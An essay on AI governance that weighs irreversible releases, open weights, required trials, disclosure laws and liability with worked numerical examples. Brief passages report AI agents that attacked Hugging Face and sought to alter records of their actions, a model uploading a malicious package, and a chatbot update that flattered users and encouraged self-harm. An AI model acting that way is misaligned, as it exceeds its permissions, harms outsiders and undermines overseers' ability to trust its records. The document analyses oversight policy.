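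The most harmful sectors should adopt a technology later if it grows faster, for two reasons. First, if a sector gets stuck with the technology, the damage grows as the technology does. At a discount rate of 4%, being stuck forever does as much damage as 71 years at today's level if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, but as much as 500 years if it grows by 3.8%. Second, most of the value of a fast-growing technology lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of it. The least harmful sector should switch sooner when growth is faster. Solving the paper's equations for that sector gives a switch after about 9 years with fast growth and 18 with slow growth.

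There are reasons to treat these numbers with some caution. In the example, the new technology is no better than the old one on day one, so there is no reason to hurry. The growth rate of 3.8% is also very close to the 4% discount rate, which gives the distant future enormous weight. If society could free a stuck sector after ten years, the loss would be about 10 years of today's damage instead of 500, and much of the case for such a long delay would disappear. The result reverses where the damage is smaller than the output, because faster growth is then a reason to adopt faster. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that the true values are hugely uncertain.

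Their result about firms is more robust. A firm applies the same test as society but counts only the damage it will bear itself, so it switches too early. In one version of the example, the firm in the most harmful sector counts a little under half of the damage. Firms then complete the switch more than 12 years too early with slow growth and more than 18 years too early with fast growth. They may also switch in the wrong order. A social media company might be among the first to adopt AI because it profits from disinformation, even if the damage to democracy is among the worst.

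A tax that rises with the damage each sector causes but doesn't pay for would correct both mistakes, but the government would have to know how large that damage is. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a blunter policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox. The government lets firms in the less harmful sectors choose whether to use the technology and bars the others from using it until a fixed date. They prove that some sandbox always improves on leaving firms alone, provided that the government can tell roughly which sectors could do the most damage.

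### How people find out about each harm

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly because they assume different ways of learning about harm. Gans calls learning that doesn't require adoption "lab learning", and adding it to the two-period model changes the advice. Suppose the chance of harm is 8%, the release is irreversible, and a laboratory could detect any harmful technology in one period. Immediate full release is worth 0.39, and the best partial release is worth 0.48. Waiting for the laboratory's result and releasing the technology only if it passes is worth 0.87.

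Real laboratory tests miss some harmful technologies. If the initial chance of harm is 15%, a test has to catch at least 37% of harmful technologies for a clean result to bring that chance below 10% and justify an irreversible release in the second period. If the test catches fewer, the government would wait a year and then have to refuse the release anyway. Anthropic's audits failed in 2026, so nobody should assume that a test will catch even 37%.

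This dispute is older than modern AI. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, answered critics who objected that sometimes only development produces the information. They agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. Off the coast of California, for instance, a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil. But they thought development was less often the only way to learn about environmental damage. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest. They considered it a question of fact whether a particular harm is more like the oil or the plants. They also asked how much development is necessary, since a few wells may be enough.

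Misinformation, disrupted schooling and lost jobs are more like the oil. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists these as harms that are hard to assess without real use. They depend on how millions of people change their behaviour, which a laboratory can't reproduce. A model's ability to help somebody make a biological weapon is more like the plants. Experts can test it before release, which is far better than waiting to learn from real cases. Hacking is in between. Testers can measure whether a model can break into a computer, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did something nobody had set out to test.

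Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may teach people about misuse, but they leave this for later research. They defend their assumption that time brings information by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is more plausible for one country than for the world. A government that delays AI in its own schools can learn from schools in other countries, but if every government waited, there would be no schools using AI to learn from.

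Gans's model is also too pessimistic about small trials. In the model, the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of use, so a trial with 1% of users would detect a harmful technology only 1% of the time. In medicine or education, a well-designed trial with a few thousand people can often reveal a common harm, though it would probably miss a rare one or one that appears only when everybody uses the technology. Where small trials work, the best first step in an irreversible release is much smaller than the half or two-thirds in the table. In a later commentary, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and efforts to make AI adoption easier to reverse.

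### From hosted models to pathogens

"Irreversible" needs a definition before anyone can sort harms by it. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and suggests asking whether the effects would fade if people stopped adding to them, and whether people could reverse them by trying.

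A hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and which customers reach over the internet, does best on these tests. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chat models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that outside evaluators then found it excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. This is the trial and error that Gans has in mind. Restoring the old version stopped the harm but didn't undo it for anyone who had already followed bad advice. A hosted model that acts on other computers can also leave things behind, like the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded.

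Published weights are much harder to take back. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, change it and pass it on. OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but nobody has a reliable way to stop people using the copies they have. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and if the developer later publishes a safer version, nobody has to switch to it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can keep a model closed and open it later, but can't reverse the decision to open it. Their framework is notable because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, is a Chinese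 developer that publishes weights itself.

A government that forbade publication would lose large benefits. Outsiders can inspect a published model, hospitals can run it without sending patients' data elsewhere, and people can adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect. The extra danger may also be small if similar weights are already public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes what OpenAI found before it published gpt-oss-120b. On questions about practical biological work, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, but open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Bengio and colleagues call the extra danger "marginal risk" and warn that many small increases can add up to a large one. This is a serious problem when decisions are made one release at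 a time, because each developer can truthfully say that its model changes very little.

A developer can't withdraw a stolen model, just as it can't withdraw a published one, and the thief's copy probably lacks the safeguards that ran on the developer's servers. Fewer people have the model at first, so the harm may be smaller, but the developer may not know about the theft. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, so a review before release comes too late to address this danger, and it matters more how well the developer guards the weights during training.

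If someone used AI to design a contagious pathogen and released it, withdrawing the model would not stop the outbreak. Vaccines and quarantines might eventually end it, but they wouldn't bring back the dead. Some of the relevant tools can no longer be withdrawn anyway, because they are open source. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*, a think tank's analysis of the report by Bengio and colleagues, states that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have a high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 biological tools surveyed have any safeguards.

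The last case is dependence, which can be hard to undo even when no single act is irreversible. A school can cancel its subscription to an AI tutor at any time, but Acemoglu and Lensman use secondary schools as their example of irreversible adoption because it may be impossible to stop pupils using language models even after it becomes clear that they learn less. Firms may have a similar problem. In *The AI Skill Trap*, Cai (2026) models workers who become skilled through practice and who produce more with AI today but learn more slowly. The workforce in the model can settle into a skilled group and a low-skill group that depends entirely on AI, and even an ideal planner can't eliminate the trap. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) find that cheaper technology can have opposite effects on similar economies. If people learn a lot, it makes the economy better off, but if they learn little,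 it can cause a lasting loss of skills.

These theoretical models show that a trap is possible, but not that one will occur. There is still little direct evidence, though heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions initial findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking. Dependence is a difficult policy problem because people can probably learn about it only by using AI, and that use makes it hard to reverse. Gans's partial release makes most sense here. An education ministry could introduce AI tutors in some schools and keep others without them for several years. It could then compare the two groups, and it would still have teachers who knew how to teach without AI.

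### Who decides before an irreversible step

When harms can be reversed, companies can take the lead in governing AI. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update without waiting for a regulator, and a rule requiring months of review before every update would have delayed many harmless ones. Companies sometimes also run limited trials voluntarily. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted a new model to a small group in April 2026 before any wider release.

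Being able to withdraw a product doesn't guarantee that anyone will withdraw it. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer tests risky products on too many people and then sells some that do more harm than good, because it bears only part of the harm and is more optimistic than the rest of society. Making the developer pay for all the harm would solve the problem if it agreed with the government about the risk, but an over-optimistic developer would expect to pay little and go ahead. They propose that a regulator require a limited trial when the danger is uncertain enough, then approve or withdraw the product based on the results. The regulator would need to control how many people can use the product, but wouldn't need to know what the developer privately believes.

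Requiring a trial gives public regulators more control than many reversible harms call for. A company could remain in charge of a flattering chatbot if outsiders could examine it and somebody had the authority to order its withdrawal. The case for requiring a trial is stronger where the harm would take a long time to notice, or where the company would lose a lot of money by withdrawing the product.

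For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend permitting those whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbidding the rest. They get this result by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any reason to begin with a trial and then expand. Gans's version is more useful here because it allows for a small start even when that start can't be reversed.

Either way, somebody has to decide before the release, and a developer is badly placed to do it. It tends to be optimistic, it bears only part of the harm, and it can't control what its competitors release. If ten developers could each publish an equally dangerous model, nine might put the chance of harm at 10% and hold back. If the tenth puts it at 4% and considers that low enough, it will publish, and the public will be exposed to the risk despite the other nine's caution. An optimist's mistake can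 be temporary if the model is hosted, because the developer can withdraw it, but published weights can't be recalled, so the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. A joint industry commitment could prevent this only if every capable developer joined and kept to it.

Public regulation has the advantage that a mistaken refusal to allow publication is usually easier to correct than a mistaken publication. An agency that keeps a model's weights closed for a year can still allow their publication later, though a law can also be hard to undo. Losing a year of benefits is a real but limited harm to the public. When the harms of AI are uncertain, this argument favors public regulation only for the irreversible step of publishing weights, and it doesn't justify requiring approval for every chatbot.

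Tse and colleagues say that the thresholds for publishing weights should be stricter than those for hosted models, because safeguards can't make up for a mistake afterwards. They add that nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to open weights. An agency that had to decide today whether a model's weights could be published would therefore have no agreed standard to apply. Its refusal also wouldn't bind a developer in another country, and several of the leading publishers of weights are Chinese.

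A workable compromise is to separate hosting a model from publishing it. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and only then decides whether to publish. The company could lead during the hosted stage, when it can still correct its mistakes, and a public body could decide whether the model is published. Hosted use alone wouldn't teach that body enough, because customers can't remove the safeguards, so testers would also have to retrain the model as a criminal might and see what it could then do. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a much longer review would often end after someone else had published an equally capable model.

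## Asking who knows about the danger

Anyone who decides whether a model is safe to release needs to know what it can do, and its developer usually finds out first. The developer's staff watch the model during training, run the first tests and read the records of its mistakes, often months before an official sees anything. This is a strong reason to let companies lead, but a company may keep bad news to itself or underestimate how serious it is.

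### What companies and officials each know

Legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough, which Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call a "technical deficit". A commentary from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, gives an example of what can follow. Its author works with companies that stopped using hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the author thinks the algorithms chose more on merit than people did alone. This is one adviser's account of some clients, but the mechanism is plausible. Officials can inspect an algorithm more easily than a manager's hunches, so they tend to regulate the algorithm.

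Expertise can't settle how much risk the public should bear, because that is a question of values. Hadfield and Clark warn of a "democratic deficit" if industry answers it while writing technical standards. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the warning comes partly from inside the industry.) Officials also know things that developers don't. A company can measure how well its model finds flaws in software, but an intelligence agency is better placed to judge how much that would help a hostile state that already employs skilled hackers.

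A company can usually hide a danger without lying. It can stop testing once the results look good enough, or describe a bad result vaguely. Optimism is harder to deal with because it is sincere. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that AI's risks are real but believes "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Someone who believes this could disclose everything and still release a model that most people would want held back.

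### When to leave the decision to the better informed

Suppose the right amount of testing for a new model is somewhere between 10 and 22 weeks, with every length equally likely. The developer knows the right number but always does two weeks less, because delay costs it money. The government doesn't know the number, so if it decides alone it will require 16 weeks. Let the loss be the square of the error, so that a four-week error is four times as bad as a two-week one. The developer's loss is then 4, and the government's average loss is 12.

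The government should therefore leave this decision to the developer, despite the developer's bias. If *b* is the bias and *σ* is the standard deviation of the right number (how far it typically lies from the average), the developer should decide when

b < σ

Here that means a bias below about 3.5 weeks. Doubling the range would raise the limit to about 7 weeks. In this example, more uncertainty favours private control, although many people treat uncertainty as a reason for public control.

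The limit on the developer's bias is lower if mistakes in one direction are worse. If testing too little is four times as bad as testing too much by the same amount, the government would require 18 weeks as a precaution, and the developer should decide only if its bias is below about 2.3 weeks. The limit also falls as officials learn. In the original example, an agency that halved its typical error should tolerate only half as much bias.

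A government that knew about the bias might ask the developer for the right number and add two weeks. But the developer would expect this and name a lower number, so the government would soon learn little from its answers. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that handing a decision to a better informed party is better than asking it for advice, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the uncertainty.

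Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A power to block releases can have this drawback because a developer facing a veto has a reason to propose whatever will pass. The conflict may well be extreme when the harm could kill many outsiders, but probably not when a chatbot annoys its developer's own customers.

Political scientists have applied similar reasoning to legislatures. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) argue in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* that the US Congress trades expertise against control. They predict that Congress will give agencies more freedom when a subject is complex and when the agencies' aims are close to its own. For example, Congress readily delegates airline safety because it needs experts, almost everyone wants fewer crashes, and failures are easy to see. It writes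 tax law in detail because its members value the power to grant tax breaks.

Congress usually attaches conditions when it delegates power. In the 257 important post-war laws that Epstein and O'Halloran examined, an average of 28% of the main provisions gave the executive some discretion, and 55% of the laws required it to report back. Earlier work by Epstein et al. found that a Congress with access to information and the power to change policy later will give broad discretion even to agencies that disagree with it. Good information can therefore partly offset a difference in aims.

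Congress has less control over a company than over an agency, whose budget it can cut. It also often relies on the people affected to complain, which political scientists call "fire alarm" oversight. This works tolerably well for chatbot users, but people who might die in an engineered epidemic can't complain about a test result they have never heard of.

*Allocating lawmaking powers* (Grajzl and Murrell, 2007) compares self-regulation with government regulation. In its model, the legislature passes an outline law that has unexpected effects. Then either the government or a body chosen by the producers adjusts the rules, and the producers' body can do this at lower cost. Under both arrangements, the government and the producers bargain over the result, and consumers take no part.

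Let *σ*² be the variance of the surprise, *p* and *c* the levels of regulation that producers and consumers want, and *α* the weight that the government gives to consumers, from 0 to 1. Self-regulation is better for society when

σ² / (p − c)² > α/2 − 3α²/4

If the government weighs both groups equally, the right-hand side is 1/16, so self-regulation is better when the typical surprise is more than a quarter of the gap between what producers and consumers want. The right-hand side is at most 1/12, so a surprise larger than about 29% of the gap is always enough. When the government gives consumers more than two-thirds of the weight, self-regulation is better even with no surprise, because the producers' influence offsets the government's bias.

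This condition doesn't depend on the size of the producers' cost advantage. A rigid government adjusts badly to surprises, but its rigidity also limits what producers can gain by bargaining with it, and the two effects grow together.

Grajzl and Murrell's model assumes that everyone learns what a surprise was at the same moment. But when an AI agent does something alarming inside a company, the company may know and the government may not. The model also leaves out the difficulty a self-regulatory body has in controlling its own members. So although AI produces many surprises, this result favours self-regulation less strongly than it may seem to. Their case for self-regulation is mainly about flexibility, and it doesn't justify secrecy.

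### When the developer is too hopeful

The better informed party in the testing example knew the truth, but the over-optimistic developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model is guessing, like everyone else. An invented example with two equally important periods illustrates their case for a required trial numerically.

Suppose a product in full use brings a benefit of 10 per period, which the developer collects as revenue. If the product is harmful, full use also does damage of 40 to outsiders. Society thinks there is a 40% chance that the product is harmful, so it expects damage of 16. The developer puts the chance at 10% and expects damage of 4. A trial on a share *s* of the population reveals whether the product is harmful with probability √*s*, so a trial on a quarter of the population has a 50% chance of finding out.

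Society estimates that it would lose 6 from full use in the first period. If it learns the truth, it expects to gain 6 in the second period, because the product has a 60% chance of being safe and worth 10. A trial is therefore worth 6√*s* − 6*s* to society, which is largest when *s* is 25%. The table shows society's estimate of what four arrangements achieve.

| Arrangement | Share using it in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
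|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | −6.0 | −6.0 | −12.0 |
| Payment after the harm | 100% | −6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Charge before release | 56% | −3.4 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Required trial, then approval or withdrawal | 25% | −1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

With no rule, a developer that bears none of the damage sells to everyone in both periods, even after learning that the product is harmful.

If the developer must pay for any damage afterwards, it expects to earn 10 and pay 4, so it still releases to everyone at once. In the second period it knows whether the product is harmful, and if it is, the developer would rather withdraw it than pay 40.

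The regulator could instead base the charge on its own estimate of the damage. A charge of 16 for full use, scaled to the number of users, stops the developer from releasing to everyone. But the developer still tests on too many people, because it is 90% sure of a good result and expects to gain 9 later instead of 6. It chooses the trial that maximises 9√*s* − 6*s*, which covers 56% of the population. A charge of 19 would reduce the trial to 25%, but the regulator can't set the right charge without knowing how hopeful the developer is. If the regulator asks, the developer can pretend to be worried so that it pays 16 instead of 19.

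Under Guerreiro and colleagues' remedy, the regulator caps the trial at 25% of the population. If the trial reveals nothing, the regulator refuses approval because it still expects more harm than benefit. All developers that would have tested on more people must stop at 25%, however optimistic they are.

In this example, payment after the harm raises the total from −12 to 0, and the required trial adds only another 1.5. The paper acknowledges that such payments work well when developers know much more than regulators and disagree with them only a little. It associates this view with the American reliance on lawsuits. Payments work less well if nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, or if the developer can't afford to pay.

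The case for the required trial also depends on whose estimate is right. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's estimate of 10% is correct, immediate full release is worth 15 and the required trial 6, so the trial leaves society worse off by 9. A minister would have to be about 86% sure that society's estimate is right to prefer this trial to payment after the harm.

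If a trial on 1% of the population revealed the truth for certain, the minister would need to be only 50% sure to require it, because the requirement would gain about 6 when society is right and lose about 6 when the developer is right. The developer would also choose a 1% trial under the charge of 16, so the charge would be as effective as the order. A regulator that wants to use this remedy should therefore put much of its effort into making small trials informative.

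The remedy asks a lot of the regulator:

- It must have a sound estimate of the product's benefits and likely harm, and know roughly how much a trial of a given size would reveal.
- It must be able to limit the number of users, which rules out published weights.
- It must see the results of the trial. The model makes them public automatically, but a real developer could hide them.
- It must be willing to withdraw a product that customers like and a powerful company wants to sell.

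Some regulators do something similar. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new financial products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. But the harm from a bad loan product is easier to see in a small trial than most of the harms people fear from AI.

### Why asking more companies may not help

A regulator with little information of its own might ask several companies and compare their answers. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows that this can fail, and that more competition can make the companies' advice less useful.

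In one model, an established company dominates the existing market and several newcomers hope to win a new one. They all know how good the new technology is, but the regulator doesn't and can't check what they tell her. A newcomer earns nothing unless she approves the technology, so one that expects to win the new market recommends approval even if the technology is harmful. The established company's recommendation is more informative because it already has a business to lose, but it supports a good technology only if it expects to win the new market.

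With ten equally capable companies, the established one has a one-in-ten chance of winning the new market. If the regulator blocks new technology unless someone persuades her to approve it, she will approve it at most a tenth of the time, however good it is. If she approves by default, the established company can change her mind only when no newcomer is lobbying for approval. This happens in the one case in ten where the established company would have won the market, so its warning of harm has no effect at least nine times in ten.

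Callander and Li use American radio to illustrate the first problem. In the 1930s RCA, the dominant company, told the federal regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and television. The regulator restricted FM, and the public waited well over a decade for a better technology.

American AI policy is closer to approval by default, because companies can release models without permission. The result suggests that officials will tend to discount a leading developer's warnings about new models, sometimes rightly, because the developer would gain if officials held back its rivals. The exact numbers don't carry over, because the theoretical model has only one leader and frontier AI has several.

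Callander and Li suggest delaying competition so that the established company has less reason to stay silent. That would be a large sacrifice to make for advice. Their result also applies only to claims that the regulator can't verify. If officials can see test results and incident records for themselves, the number of competitors matters much less.

### What governments find out now

American officials have several ways of getting such evidence, and outside evaluators now have another.

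| Channel | What it reveals | To whom | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, a report on each new model, serious incidents | The public, except that incidents go to a state office | Redacted passages, most raw test results, individual incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar information, with faster incident reports | The public and a state office | Whatever the developer hasn't noticed |
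| Federal order of June 2026 | A model's hacking ability before release | Federal security agencies | From the public, the tests and the terms |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | The company's internal work, seen at close range | METR, then readers of its reports | Narrow redactions |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Work within an agreed scope | Four organisations, then readers of their reports | Confidential material, and possibly recent findings |

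California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places the most duties on developers with over $500m in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't request the incident reports, though from 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries.

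Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. If none of these occurs, a developer must still report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, but nobody was hurt. Whether a developer must report a case like that depends on the meaning of "materially", which the developer is the first to interpret. A company that deliberately misinterprets it risks a fine of at most $1m per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's full duties.

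New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cuts the reporting time to 72 hours. The deadline helps only after somebody has noticed the incident. One of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January 2026 and came to light seven months later, in August, so a 72-hour limit would have brought the report forward only by days.

The federal government can look at models before release if companies let it. The president's order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before they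 release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

This arrangement deals well with the technical deficit, because the National Security Agency employs people who understand hacking. But the test covers only hacking, so it won't show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. It also comes only shortly before release, and isn't designed to catch accidents like the break-ins of 2026, which happened while companies were testing their own models.

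The secrecy is partly justified, because publishing the test would let developers train their models to do well on it and might help attackers. But the White House also withheld the voluntary framework. In August it wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still not public in September. Concealing who takes part doesn't protect the test, and it prevents voters from finding out whether a company has refused.

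The evaluators inside companies probably see the most. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

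METR's visit to OpenAI after the July attack shows how valuable access can be, because it produced an account of the agents' behaviour that no published safety plan could have supplied. But comparing METR's staff to bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a supervisor who can give the bank orders, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator that wants to keep its access also has a reason to be tactful, a problem that licensed verifiers may share. A request to delay publishing a finding matters most just before a release, because a month's delay could make the finding too late to affect the decision.

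In the United States, the people who see the most evidence have little authority to act on it. METR can't stop a release, and the June order doesn't give federal testers the power to do so either. California's office can receive a summary of a risk but can't order a developer to wait. A legislature could narrow this gap by requiring companies to pass evaluators' unredacted findings to an agency that can act on them. Officials wouldn't have to design the tests. The legislature would also have to require companies to give evaluators access, because a company that now welcomes them might otherwise let them see less.

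## Asking who bears the harm

A developer that finds a danger in its model has a strong reason to remove it if the danger would reduce its sales, but much less reason if the danger threatens strangers. This is why the firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model adopt a harmful technology too early. Economists call harm to people other than the developer and its customers external harm, and it is the usual argument for giving government the lead. But officials don't bear most of the harm of AI either, and they have other reasons to be too strict or too lax.

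### What developers gain from caution

Customers already avoid products with some faults. A bank, for example, won't trust its core work to a language model that sometimes invents facts. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a company that solved this problem would win a lot of business. Companies therefore don't need a law to make them work on it. Trout expects competition to reduce most accidents that are frequent and hurt users. But competition does little to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, because customers can't tell which developer has made it less likely.

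Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, cites reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research prioritized more. Fewer wanted it prioritized "much more" when the question gave biased AI as an example of what such research covers. Trout concludes that companies particularly neglect catastrophic risks, though the effect of a small change in wording is weak evidence for that.

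Racing makes the neglect worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra month of testing would save a developer $0.5bn in expected losses from accidents. The delay costs $0.1bn if its only rival also waits. If the rival releases at once, the developer instead loses $2bn of business to it. Each developer then does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does, although each would be $0.4bn better off if both waited than if neither did. Both would gain from a rule that made them wait, so a developer that asks for regulation may be sincere.

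Making developers pay for all the harm they cause can also lead to too little innovation. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, note that an inventor never collects the full value of a breakthrough, because others build on it. A company would therefore pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

### When the harm is larger than the company

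Liability is supposed to make developers pay for the harm they cause others, but a court can't take more than a company has. Suppose a company worth $50bn has a 1% chance each year of causing $1,000bn of harm. The expected harm is $10bn a year, but the company expects to pay only 1% of $50bn, or $0.5bn. Liability therefore gives it only 5% of the incentive it would have if it had to pay for all the harm.

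A precaution that costs $1bn a year and halves the risk would save society $5bn a year but the company only $0.25bn, so the company would not take it. A precaution that reduced the harm from $1,000bn to $100bn would save the company nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes.

In 2025, Trout collected figures on which developers could pay a $20bn claim. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, and start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere clearly couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to if their investors had been willing to put in more money. These figures are old for such a fast-growing industry, but a higher valuation doesn't necessarily mean a start-up could compensate victims, because much of its value is profit that investors expect later, and a catastrophe could wipe that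 out before any court ruled.

Trout doubts that the inability to pay is the main problem, and guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents. Trout thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more. Trout may be right about a $20bn claim, but the harm in the example is fifty times larger.

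### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after a harm and safety rules set before it. The table applies them to two harms of AI.

| Test | A chatbot encourages a user's self-harm | A model helps someone start an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer, which can study the conversations | Divided: the developer knows the model, and government knows more about weapons |
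| Can the company pay? | Usually | No |
| Might it escape being sued? | Sometimes, because the cause is hard to prove | Probably, because investigators may never learn which model helped |
| What does each system cost to run? | Lawsuits cost money only when somebody is hurt | Testing every powerful model costs money each year, but little compared with the harm |

Liability does fairly well in the first column and badly in the second. Only the first test gives it much support for epidemics, since officials who know less than the developer may require the wrong precautions. Break-ins by AI agents are harder to classify because the developer can usually pay for the damage, but the victim may not know who attacked, and a developer that has lost track of its agents may not know either.

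Shavell found that societies had mostly chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly restricting activities that seriously endangered health or the environment. AI is hard to fit into this division because the same model can cause both kinds of harm.

Governments can use both liability and regulation, and *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that this is generally best. To see why, suppose half of all developers should spend $4m on testing a model and the other half, whose models are more dangerous, should spend $8m. The loss is again the square of the error. A regulator that can't tell the two groups apart requires $6m from everyone, so each developer's spending is off by $2m and the loss is 4.

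Under liability alone, developers know how dangerous their models are but expect to escape part of the bill. If they spend three-quarters of the right amount, they spend $3m and $6m, and the average loss is 2.5. If the regulator adds a minimum of $4m, the safer half spends exactly the right amount and liability still pushes the others to $6m, so the average loss falls to 2. (A safe harbour, which protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a standard, would remove that push.)

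The best minimum here is lower than the $6m the regulator would need without lawsuits. But if developers expected to pay only 5% of the harm, liability would add almost nothing, and the regulator should go back to $6m. The larger the possible harm, the more safety depends on the public rule.

### Whether the law can repair liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil accepts that ordinary compensation fails when the harm would bankrupt the company, but he wants to strengthen liability rather than rely mainly on an agency. Other scholars have argued that lawsuits should fill gaps until proper regulation exists. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, his proposal would make developers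 pay for harm even if they had been careful, carry more insurance the more dangerous their models could be, and sometimes pay punitive damages.

Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation. Weil would impose them when a company causes an accident it can afford to compensate, through conduct that also risked a catastrophe too large for it to cover. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

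The $50bn company could not pay for $950bn of the harm from a possible catastrophe, which is an expected $9.5bn a year at an annual risk of 1%. If its conduct also causes one small accident a year, a court could make up the difference by adding $9.5bn in punitive damages to each award. If small accidents happen only once in ten years, the court would have to add $95bn, which the company doesn't have. Punitive damages can therefore make up the difference only for dangers that also cause small accidents at least every five years or so.

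The court would also have to estimate the risk of the catastrophe. With one small accident a year, the extra penalty per accident would be $0.95bn if the risk is 0.1% and $38bn if it is 4%. American courts would struggle to award either amount after a minor break-in, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Penalties this large would also give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents, which are the evidence regulators most need.

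Under compulsory insurance, an insurer loses money when a developer is careless. The insurer can inspect the developer, charge more for bad practices or refuse coverage. But an insured developer also has less to lose from an accident. Whether insurance reduces harm overall depends on which effect is larger.

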